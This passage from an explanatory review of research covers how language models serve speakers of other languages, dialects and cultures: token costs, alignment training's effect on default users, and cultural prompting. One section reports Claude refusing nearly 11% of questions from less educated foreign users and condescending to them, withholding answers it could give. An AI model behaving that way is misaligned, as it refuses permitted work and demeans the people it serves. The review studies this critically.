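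Anthropic's figures probably understate the gap in ordinary use. The models ran at their highest reasoning setting, which uses more tokens than many users would pay for. Anthropic also left out questions that safety filters blocked or the model didn't answer. These made up as much as 1.7% of the questions for a given score, which is more than Fable 5.2's entire shortfall in Yoruba. The 14 languages covered besides English don't include Khmer, Odia or Santali, which have some of the highest token premiums. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a model writes well in a language. On the multi-turn tasks in *Language Equality has a Price*, the median shortfall was 10%.

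Equally accurate answers can differ in how useful they are. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) describes Anthropic's July 2026 research on how Claude's manner varies with language. In English and Russian, Claude tended to challenge the user's assumptions, while in Indonesian it carried out requests without mentioning its own uncertainty. An Indonesian speaker might get as many correct answers as an English speaker but less warning about the wrong ones.

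### English from people who don't write the standard kind

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested models in one language, keeping the questions the same and changing what it told the models about the user. Each multiple-choice question followed a short biography that varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The study tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small Llama 3 8B on 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions.

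On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude and Llama were all significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when the prompt had no biography. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both. On the science questions, Claude and Llama did somewhat worse for these users, while GPT-4's losses were small enough to be due to chance. Country of origin mattered less for highly educated users. Claude did worse for those from Iran, but GPT-4 and Llama did essentially as well for those from Iran as for those from China and the United States.

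Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. In one refusal, it described the terminology as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude answered some of the same questions correctly for other users, so in those cases it withheld an answer it could give.

The models tested date from 2024. People rarely begin a question by describing their background, although a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could already have that information. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that such texts tend towards caricature, which may have exaggerated the effect. The experiment also left the wording of the questions unchanged, so it measured how models react to a stated background and provides little evidence of how well they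 understand unusual English.

*TokSuite* comes closer to testing that. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers. They then had native speakers rewrite simple questions, such as one about the capital of France, with the spelling mistakes, grammatical errors and typing habits of real users. The questions were in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The results below are averages over the 14 models, and each drop is a share of the accuracy on the original questions.

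| Change to the question | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors | 11% | 8% |
| Typos, missing spaces, scanning errors | 15% | 21% |
| Foreign keyboard or Latin letters | not tested | 31% |
| Accent marks added, left out or wrong | not tested | 44% |

Someone who types Turkish on an English keyboard writes "s" instead of "ş". A reader hardly notices, but the tokenizer may not have that spelling in its vocabulary and may split the word into pieces that the model has seldom seen together. When English questions had spelling and grammar errors, a model that read single bytes lost 4% of its accuracy, while one with Mistral's Tekken tokenizer lost 18%.

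The most robust tokenizer overall, TokenMonster, learned its vocabulary from English alone and has only 32,000 entries. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it does well because it splits different forms of a word more consistently, such as "hello" with and without a space in front. Neither fertility nor parity between languages explained which models were robust, so a tokenizer that encodes a language in few tokens may not help people who misspell it. However, TokenMonster's model did worse on the original questions.

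Some of the measured drop comes from how Altıntaş and colleagues chose the questions. They kept those that most of their models answered correctly, including some that a model had got right by luck, and any rewording can turn a lucky answer into a wrong one. Their models are also small and had no alignment training. In a separate comparison, increasing the size from 300 million to 7 billion parameters reduced the average drop only from 26% to 22%, and much larger commercial models were modestly more robust.

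Neither experiment isolates English dialects such as African American English or Indian English. A dialect has its own regular grammar, which a model could learn from enough text, while spelling mistakes vary from writer to writer, so results for people learning English can't substitute for a test of dialects. A fair test would ask dialect speakers to write the same questions in their dialect and in standard English, and would compare the answers without telling the model who was asking.

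### Switching to English

Many people who speak another language avoid these problems by writing to the model in English or using a program to translate. How much they save depends heavily on who translates. The table gives the cost, at GPT-4o's prices, of a question that takes 100 tokens in English and an answer that takes 400. GPT-4o needs 1.82 times as many tokens for Marathi. The last column adds the 2,000 tokens of reasoning (3,640 in Marathi) that a reasoning model with the same prices might use.

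| Method | Without reasoning | With reasoning in the working language |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer in Marathi | 0.77 cents | 4.41 cents |
| The model translates the question and the answer | 1.40 cents | 3.40 cents |
| The user writes and reads English | 0.43 cents | 2.43 cents |

Translating with the same model nearly doubles the cost of a simple exchange, because the model writes the question and answer in English as well as the final answer in Marathi. Translating saves money only if the model does a lot of intermediate work that it would otherwise do in Marathi, so it wouldn't save money with a model that already reasons in English. Using a cheaper program for the translation would reduce the added cost.

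Whether translation improves accuracy depends on how often the translated question still has the same answer. Ignoring lucky guesses, it helps when

share of questions that survive translation > accuracy in the user's language ÷ accuracy in English

For DeepSeek V3 on AfriMMLU, translation would have helped if it preserved the answer to more than 61% of questions (54.0 ÷ 88.4), which even a mediocre translator would do. For Yoruba, the threshold is 87% with Haiku 5.5 and 98.5% with Fable 5.2, the best model. Few translators are likely to exceed 98.5%, so translation would probably make Fable 5.2's answers worse. A model that doesn't understand a language well is also a poor choice to translate questions for itself, since it will carry its misunderstanding into the English version.

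Even these thresholds are too favourable to English. The test questions were originally written in English, so a perfect translation restores the original. A question that begins in Hindi may contain distinctions that English lacks. Hindi speakers call a father's brother *chacha* and a mother's brother *mama*, but a translator may write "uncle" for both. In a question about inheritance, the two can have different rights, and the English version won't specify which one the user meant. When the answer is translated back into Hindi, "uncle" may become the wrong word.

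Writing one's own language in Latin letters is a smaller change than switching to English. It used far fewer tokens on older tokenizers, but Anthropic recommends the native script for the best results. The 31% drop in *TokSuite* also suggests that the native script works better, although that figure includes the effect of other typing problems.

People who write English confidently gain the most from switching to English, because they pay the English price, avoid a translator's mistakes and can check the answer themselves. Someone with weak English may phrase the question badly, misread the reply, or fail to notice that the model has misinterpreted the question. People who know no English depend on a translator and often can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the model or from the translation.

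## Whom default answers suit, before and after alignment training

Users who write fluent English can still get unsuitable answers. A Jain family that asks for a wedding menu in perfect English still gets one with beef, salmon and champagne. To find out whether alignment training is responsible, researchers have to identify a model's default user and then check whether the training changed who that user is.

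### Detecting a default user

Malaviya and colleagues studied which users GPT-4o's default answers suit best. For each of several characteristics, such as age, income and culture, they selected up to 1,000 questions whose best answer depends on it. GPT-4o answered them without any information about the user. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for each kind of user, such as children, teenagers and seniors. The ratings were highest for people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults.

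However, Gemini may have its own default user. If its ratings are based on American budgets, they may not reflect that a suggestion is unaffordable elsewhere. Malaviya and colleagues compared its ratings with people's on 25 questions each for age, culture and income. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, so the income result is weak. The human raters were also guessing how well an answer would suit people unlike themselves.

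Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people directly which answers they wanted for themselves. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose one of four answers to each. Three of the answers expressed different values, mostly along two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

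People's choices varied widely in all five countries. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered. The models leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi, so a model's default user can change with the language.

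The 41% is not a satisfaction rate, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the fourth answer on the list, an ordinary one from Meta's Llama 3.3. Someone who usually liked the ordinary answer is therefore counted only when they chose a different one. The result does show that people's preferences vary much more than models' answers do.

### Dialects, languages and opinions

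In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models made from them. They studied nine small models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, some before alignment, some after supervised tuning (training on example answers) and some after preference tuning (training on choices between answers).

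To test how models handle English dialects, Ryan and colleagues had them guess the secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives clues and another guesses. The base version of Mistral succeeded about 8% of the time, whether the players spoke American, Nigerian or Indian English. The table shows how many percentage points two versions gained from supervised tuning.

| Players' English | Mistral SFT | OpenChat |
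|---|---|---|
| American | 29.3 | 36.3 |
| Nigerian | 20.3 | 27.9 |
| Indian | 15.2 | 20.3 |

The models got better at all three dialects, but the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference tuning changed little. Ryan and colleagues conclude that alignment increased the disparity, but it may have exposed a difference that was already there. The base model failed more than nine times out of ten, perhaps because it didn't follow the instructions, so its similar scores are weak evidence that it understood the dialects equally well. The players also chose their own clues, so the American conversations may have been easier.

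Alignment helped many languages other than English. On a reading comprehension test in nine languages, most scores rose significantly and none fell significantly. On a second test, which asked models to find an answer in a passage, the results depended on the training examples. Tülu improved in most languages. Its developers had meant to train it in English, but about 13% of its examples were in other languages. Zephyr, whose examples were 99.9% English, got significantly worse in six of the nine languages. All four chat models got worse in Bengali, by between 0.8% and 12.7%. Tülu's 1.3 million examples included 71 in Bengali, and Zephyr's included none.

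Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. The base version of Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, while the chat version was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Both versions were closer to American opinion than to Jordanian or Chinese opinion, and the gap was larger in the chat version, growing from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. The gaps for Germany and Australia did not change significantly. Because these figures are differences between countries, agreement with Nigerians may have fallen or may only have risen less than agreement with Americans.

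An earlier study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), found a similar shift within the United States. It compared nine models with American poll results, using a score that is 1 when a model's answers have the same distribution as a group's. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 for very conservative people and 0.774 for liberals. For text-davinci-003, a version tuned with human feedback, the scores were 0.661 and 0.721. The score fell for both groups, but about twice as much for very conservative people.

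The model ada, one of the smallest base models in the study, scored highest for every ideological group. A weak model that spreads its answers almost evenly over the options can resemble a divided public without representing anyone's views. The same problem affects a finding by Rozado that *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites as evidence that alignment shapes a model's worldview. Rozado found that most chat models lean left and that their base versions are fairly neutral, but random answers would also look neutral on average.

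### Comparisons on newer models

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested the base model Llama 3.1 70B and each stage of the training that turned it into Tülu 3. Each prompt described a real participant in the World Values Survey, with details such as age, country, religion and general outlook, and the model predicted that person's answer to one of six questions. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions vary as much as the real answers.

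| Stage | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference tuning | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After further reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised tuning removed much more of the variety in the model's predicted answers for people in Nigeria, Kenya or Indonesia than for Germans or Americans, and raised accuracy only from 50.3% to 51.2%. The base model's predictions matched the real distribution of answers better than the tuned model's did, so at least some of its variety reflected real differences among people. A Nigerian user who describes their background to an aligned model may therefore still get an answer written for a stereotypical Nigerian.

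The gap between Western and other countries was between 0.20 and 0.43 in every aligned model outside Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B family, where it was at most 0.08 before any tuning on survey data. The base model may therefore matter as well as the alignment method. Developers also want some of the uniformity. When asked whether a man is justified in beating his wife, GPT-4o predicted "never" for every participant, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. The prediction was poor, but few people would want a chatbot's own advice on this question to vary.

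Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, also found that supervised tuning has the most influence on a model's values, and that the training examples determine which way they shift. They trained a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and it became 38 points more likely to take a neutral position on immigration. When they instead used Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, it became 15 points more likely to support immigration. Preference tuning usually changed the model's values less, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to express the same values, but one method made the model 27 points more likely to take a supportive position on climate change.

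Alignment training can shift models in opposite directions. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, gave models situations in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference, such as waiting for the host when you would rather eat while the food is hot. The aligned versions of Llama and Qwen favoured the personal preference more often, and those of DeepSeek and Mistral favoured the custom more often, than their base versions did.

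Surveys are also an imperfect way to measure a model's values. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes earlier work in which rewording the questions and answers changed the results considerably. According to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), models from the United States, Europe and China all come out close to Western populations, and a model adapted for Arabic did not move towards Arab countries. The study attributes this mainly to the test, which reduces ten questions in English to a position on a two-dimensional map. These problems are a good reason to distrust claims that a model has the values of a particular country. They matter less for before-and-after comparisons that use the same questions, although base and chat models may react differently to the same prompt.

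### How pooled preferences favour a majority

Take again the 80% of raters who prefer the menu with salmon and champagne (A) and the 20% who prefer a vegetarian one (B). Developers often use such choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, on the assumption that

share of raters who prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 80% of people prefer A, the difference between the scores is ln(80 ÷ 20), or about 1.39. A scores higher for everyone, including the people who prefer B.

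The next step is to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its starting point. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) shows that, in theory, this training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(β(r_A − r_B)). The number β is larger when training puts more weight on the score and less on staying close to the starting point. In this example, training multiplies the odds by 4^β. The table shows how often the model would give answer A after training, depending on how often it did so before.

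| β | A was 20% before | A was 50% before | A was 80% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 2 | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.98% |

If the model initially gave both answers equally often, a β of 1 reproduces the raters' split, and a higher β makes the minority's answer rare. A model that already favoured A ends up with a stronger bias towards A than either its original text or the raters would produce alone. The default user can therefore come partly from the original text and partly from alignment.

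If users divide 80 to 20 like the raters, and each asks again until they get the answer they want, then with an even start everyone needs two attempts on average. After training with a β of 2, people who want A need 1.06 attempts and people who want B need 17. The first answer now satisfies 76% of users instead of 50%, but the average number of attempts rises from 2 to 4.25. Hardly anyone would ask 17 times when they could add a sentence of explanation. Still, training that raises average approval can also increase users' total work, and all of the increase falls on the minority.

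In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of amplification on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used poll questions whose majority answer differed between two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied one group's share of the training examples from 0% to 100%. With all five training procedures, the larger group's share of the model's answers exceeded its share of the examples, at least on questions covered in training. This happened even with supervised tuning alone, which uses no reward model. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed much closer to the mix in the examples.

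Balanced training data does not always remove an existing bias. Liu and colleagues also retrained models that already favoured one party. Supervised tuning on balanced examples made them roughly neutral, but direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference tuning, left them close to where they had started. Strongly biased models needed a clear majority of examples from the other side. A company that recruits a representative group of raters could therefore still end up with a model that suits the same default user as before.

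Strong one-sided training can also make a model harder to correct. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. The models increasingly failed to take the other side when prompted to, mostly on questions where they also couldn't tell which answer expressed which side. By the end, Llama 3.1 almost never followed instructions for both sides of a question. A little extra training in recognising the two sides brought its success rate above 90%, and it mostly kept its default. Recognising the sides and following instructions to take either one are therefore closely linked, but Dierking and colleagues caution that the result doesn't prove that losing one ability caused the loss of the other. Commercial training is much less one-sided than theirs, but the experiment suggests that developers can keep a default without making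 it hard for other users to override.

### Who the raters are

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned mostly from English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. According to Ryan and colleagues, most human preference datasets published since then come with no information about who the raters were. For three of the four chat models in their study, the feedback came from GPT-4 instead of people. Training one model on another's feedback can pass on the other model's default user. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's answers picked up that model's political preferences even when the training text contained no opinion questions.

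Some newer collections record each rater's background. The table compares two of them with HH, an older collection from Anthropic.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Records who made each choice | no | yes | yes |

PRISM has raters from 75 countries, but Zhang and colleagues found that diverse raters are not enough. Raters can only choose from the answers they see, and those usually come from models that have already had alignment training. Only 15% of four-answer sets produced in the usual way included an answer with traditional values. A rater who wanted such an answer would usually have had to pick a secular one, and the data would record that choice as a preference.

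Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the answers from PRISM that best expressed a given value, then fine-tuned models on those choices. When GPT-4o judged which answers expressed the value better, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time. The researchers then had a single model write four answers representing diverse values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. Models trained on these sets won about 70% to 90% of the comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such data but not whether people would prefer the answers. The researchers then used the same method to build Community Alignment, with human raters from their five survey countries.

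The training prompts matter too. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) found cultural content, such as holidays, food or local customs, in 65% of a sample of web text for training base models. The share was 12% in a collection for supervised tuning, 18% in one for preference tuning and less than 1% in one for reasoning. These figures exaggerate the decline, because the paper counted whole documents in the web text but only the prompts in the other collections. The users' side of real chatbot conversations is a fairer comparison. Its share was 24%, twice that of the supervised-tuning collection.

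In *CARE* (2025), training on preferences about specific cultures improved models' cultural awareness more than training on general preference collections with 3 to 17 times as many comparisons. It helped little when the base model had hardly any information about a culture, as with Japan.

Even with good data from every group, developers have to decide what to do when groups disagree. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites a proof that a single reward model cannot serve diverse groups equitably, and a proposal to maximise the benefit to the worst-off group instead. In the 80 to 20 example, the model would then give A and B equally often, so each group would get its preferred answer half the time, whereas always giving A would satisfy 80% of users. Dierking and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer sets a target mix of perspectives and training balances it against the reward.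 If ordinary training gives A 94% of the time, an even target with the same weight would reduce that to 80%.

A model with information about the user can satisfy both groups. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that train a separate reward model for each group, or estimate each person's preferences from a few choices. But users have to provide information about themselves, or the system has to infer it and may get it wrong.

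### Burden shifted, inherited or reduced unequally

This evidence could mean that alignment training reduces effort for all users, though unequally. Mistral's success with Nigerian English rose from about 8% to at least 28%, and base models are so awkward that hardly anyone would want to use one instead. This reading fits most of the results on tasks with a correct answer. Bengali is the clearest exception, but developers could probably have avoided the loss there by including more examples.

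Alignment may also leave an older skew in place. Ryan and colleagues used the reward model that trained Starling, a chat model built on Mistral, to score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. The resulting ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans. Yet Starling's own answers did not follow that ranking and stayed close to those of the other Mistral models, including the base version. Preference tuning apparently had little effect on a subject its prompts didn't cover, so the default there came from earlier training.

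The argument that alignment training shifts the burden from some users to others is strongest where they want incompatible answers, because a model that gives one group's answer more often must give the other's less often. Llama 2's move from Nigerian towards American opinion and the greater loss of variety for non-Western countries in Llama 3.1 both suggest such a shift. But these studies measure how closely answers match surveys, and a Nigerian user might still find the chat model much easier to correct than the base model. To measure a shift in effort, researchers would have to give people from several groups the same tasks with two chat models that differ only in their alignment data, and record how many turns and how much time each person needs.

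## Experiments that add cultural context to the prompt

The simplest way to correct an unsuitable default is cultural prompting, which means telling the model what country, culture or identity the answer should fit. Most experiments measure how much this changes the answers, which shows what users gain from the extra words but not how hard it is for them to work out what to add.

### Naming a country in survey questions

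In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) tested cultural prompting for 107 countries and territories. The final version of their study covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Their ten questions, such as whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad, came from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey with a European counterpart.

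The ten answers place each country at a point on a map whose axes are the two World Values Survey scales, survival to self-expression and traditional to secular. A model's answers give a point on the same map, and the cultural distance is the straight line between the two:

d = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

Tao and colleagues first told each model to answer as "an average human being", then as one born and living in a particular country. When the prompt named no country, the distance between GPT-4o's answers and a country's own ranged from 0.20 for Finland to 4.10 for Jordan. Naming the country reduced the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, and Jordan's fell to 0.36.

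For 19% to 29% of countries and territories, depending on the model, naming the country in the prompt didn't help or made the fit worse. With GPT-4o, Finland's distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and Switzerland's from 0.45 to 2.48. The default already suited both countries, so almost any change would make the fit worse, and users there can leave the country out of the prompt. Taiwan's distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94, so people there got a poor fit either way. Users can't easily tell which case applies to them, because they don't see the answer a different prompt would have produced.

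Newer models are just as uneven. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured distances on a different scale, before and after a system prompt named the country:

| Country | GPT-5, no country | GPT-5, country named | DeepSeek V3.1, no country | DeepSeek V3.1, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 83 | 52 | 98 |
| France | 205 | 159 | 153 | 209 |
| India | 187 | 128 | 168 | 81 |
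| China | 237 | 181 | 258 | 180 |
| Japan | 255 | 253 | 252 | 98 |
| Iran | 202 | 203 | 154 | 126 |

Naming a country in the prompt can change a model's answers a lot without bringing them close to that country. When the prompt named Iran, GPT-5's answers changed and ended up 84 from China, much closer to China than the answers it gave when the prompt named China.

The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of Tao and colleagues on five open-weight models. They compared a handwritten line, "You are a citizen of X", with instructions tuned by a program called DSPy. A second model proposes wordings, and DSPy tries each one on the first model with the survey questions and keeps the one that gives the smallest average distance. They tuned on 80% of the countries and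 tested on the rest, rotating which countries were held out. The last column shows the strongest of their four set-ups.

| Model | No country | Handwritten line | Tuned instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Tuning the wording beat the handwritten line on four of the five models, but did worse than it in seven of ten comparisons when a much smaller model proposed the wordings. A developer could run such a search once for everyone, but an ordinary user has no survey to compare the model's answers with and has to judge a wording by whether the answer looks right.

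All of these results come from short survey answers in English. Tao, Eren and their colleagues also rely on the two-dimensional map whose validity other researchers dispute. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that the results carry over to everyday use.

### Four levels of context

*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) asks about everyday life instead of values. Each of its 304 questions offers four answers that are all normal somewhere. For "What do people usually have for breakfast?", the options are eggs (United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (United Kingdom). The models see the options without the place names. Arora and colleagues put the questions to six models with four levels of context and rotated the order of the options.

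| Level | What the prompt adds | How often models chose the target culture's option |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | nothing | 25% on average, by construction |
| C1 | a line giving the user's location | 43% to 57% |
| C2 | the location and "The User wants a locally appropriate, familiar realistic choice" | 50% to 66% |
| C3 | one fact about each of the four options, with no location | no target |

DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B responded most to context, and GPT-5.4 Nano responded least. Even the top two failed to follow the most explicit request about a third of the time.

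At C0, the United Kingdom and the United States received 18.2% and 17.0% of the models' choices, adjusted for how often each culture's options appeared. Ethiopia and northern Nigeria received 3.0% each. An even split among the twelve cultures would give each 8.3%. Each question offers options from only four of the twelve, so when a culture's option was available, models chose it at roughly three times these rates, or about 55% of the time for the United Kingdom and 9% for northern Nigeria.

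When the prompt included both the location and the request, the rate rose to 41% for northern Nigeria, from 9% to 49% for Ethiopia, and from 14% to 55% for the Indian state of Assam. Despite these large gains, a northern Nigerian who adds both lines still gets a northern Nigerian answer less often than a British user who adds nothing gets a British one.

Arora and colleagues conclude that prompting widens the gap between cultures. They compare four favoured cultures with northern Nigeria, Ethiopia and Assam, and report that the gap grew in every model, from 0.10–0.12 at C0 to 0.15–0.19 at C2. But the C0 and C2 figures appear to be on different scales. The C0 figure is a gap between shares of all choices. The C2 figure is probably a gap between success rates, because if it were also based on shares, the twelve shares would add up to more than 100%. When both are expressed as success rates,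 the gap shrinks from about 30 percentage points to 17.

The same problem affects the finding that the location line alone helped British users more than northern Nigerians. The reported rise of 44 to 58 points for the United Kingdom is impossible for most models if they already chose the British option 55% of the time. On a common scale, the British rate rose by very roughly 7 to 21 points and the northern Nigerian rate by 19 to 31. Context therefore helps the neglected cultures more, but their rates start so much lower that they remain lower.

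At C3, the prompt included facts such as porridge being a common breakfast in West Java and toast a staple in the United Kingdom. The combined British and American share barely changed, from 35% to 36%. Arora and colleagues take this as a sign that the default is deeply entrenched. But none of these facts was about where the user lived, so they gave the model no reason to prefer porridge to toast. The result is evidence that balanced information doesn't make a model's choices balanced, but it doesn't show much about the effect of facts about a particular user.

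### Naming a country or stating a custom

Users mostly want written answers, and the kind of context in the prompt makes a large difference to those answers. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 situations from the Cultural Atlas, a website that profiles customs in many countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the profile, the host should put it aside and open it later. Three models gave advice in their own words, and two other models judged whether the advice matched the documented custom. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched.

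| The prompt gives | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the situation | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| the country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| the country and the real custom | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| the country and a false custom | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

When the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 21.8 to 26.3 points more often than the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. Arif and colleagues also compared the models' internal states with and without a country in the prompt, and found that naming the United States changed them least.

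Users had to state the custom itself to get above 90%. That works for an Indonesian who already knows the custom and wants help with an invitation, but it doesn't help someone who has just moved to Jakarta and is asking what the custom is.

The models also accepted false customs stated in the prompt. Only 5% to 7.5% of answers were still correct when the prompt attributed the false custom to a guide to local customs, compared with 43% to 91% when the user expressed doubt about it. Blocking the false statement inside Llama and Gemma brought back about as many correct answers as when the prompt had never contained it, so the models still contained the correct information but didn't use it. A user who adds context therefore has to make sure it is correct and mention any doubts about it.

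### An instruction that changed almost nothing

Users sometimes find that a model ignores a culture they have already named. In *CoCoA*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a further instruction helps. They used fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as one where the missing word is a typical Korean dessert drink, and compared the probabilities of local words like *sikhye* (a sweet rice drink) and Western ones like "espresso". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the Western word scores higher, after adjusting for how common each word is. It should be near 0 when the sentence names a culture and near 50 when it doesn't.

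A short instruction described the model as a person with, for example, a Korean background. A longer version added a request to think about how Korean culture differs from Western cultures. For sentences that named a culture, Llama 3.1 8B's average score across ten languages was 36.4 with no instruction, 36.2 with the short one and 36.9 with the long one.

This version of Llama was a base model with no training in following instructions, so it is not very surprising that it hardly changed. But Qwen3 8B, which does have such training, hardly changed either, going from 41.7 to 41.1 and 41.7. The sentences already named the culture, and the instructions only repeated that information. The experiment suggests that repeating the culture more emphatically is a poor remedy, but it doesn't contradict the gains that Arif and colleagues found, where the country was new information.

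Further training on pairs of sentences with and without a cultural cue lowered the score to 15.2 for Llama and 24.9 for Qwen. Such training requires access to the model's parameters, which users of a commercial service don't have.

### What the extra context costs

In tokens, context is cheap. If c is its length in English tokens, P the tokenization premium, n the number of requests that include it and p the price per input token, it costs

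c × P × n × p

Common English words are usually single tokens, so counting words and punctuation marks gives a fair estimate of the token count. A location line like the one in *DiSCo* has about 8 tokens, the location and request together have about 19, and the longer instruction in *CoCoA* has about 39. In a ten-turn conversation, the model receives the context ten times because each request repeats the earlier turns. The table gives the total cost in US cents at GPT-4o's price and premiums.

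| Context | English | Marathi | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location line | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Location and request | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Longer instruction | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

If each turn has a question of 100 English tokens and an answer of 400, the whole conversation costs 9.9 cents in English and 18 in Marathi, so even the longer instruction adds only about 1%. A second round, with a corrected question and a new answer, costs about 0.55 cents in English, while including the instruction once costs 0.01 cents. On cost alone, the instruction is worth adding if it prevents a second round in about one conversation out of 50. The premium doesn't affect this threshold, because it multiplies both costs.

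Typing the longer instruction on a phone might take a minute, which is worth about 8 cents to someone who earns $5 an hour. That is more than 40 times what the instruction's tokens cost over the whole Marathi conversation.

Typing the extra context is also the easiest step. The user first has to notice that the answer rests on an assumption. That is easy for a vegetarian who sees beef on a menu, but hard for a newcomer reading plausible advice about presents. Then they have to work out which fact is missing. A Jain couple who only add "India" to their request for a wedding menu may well get potatoes and onions, which many Jains don't eat, because the model takes "India" to mean the country's majority. Finally, they need a wording the model acts on, and the experiments with tuned instructions show how much results can vary with wording.

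Default users skip all of these steps because their answer already fits at the first level. According to *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), when prompts didn't name a country, 33.1% of answers fitted the United States best and 26.9% fitted the United Kingdom best. People in these countries usually don't need to know that adding context would change the answer.

### Stereotypes, disclosure and misplaced context

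When a prompt names a culture, the answer can caricature it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared questions in English that named a culture with questions in the local language that didn't. Naming the culture made the answers more alike and more stereotypical. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026), some details that models used to mark a character's nationality matched entries in a catalogue of stereotypes, and raters from the regions concerned judged how offensive they were. The user then has to remove the clichés, even though adding context was supposed to save that kind of work.

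Some researchers add a warning against stereotypes to the prompt. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) includes a prompt for an answer based on values widely shared in the target culture, "avoiding stereotypes". The warning adds only a few tokens, but a model can't follow it unless it can distinguish customs from stereotypes.

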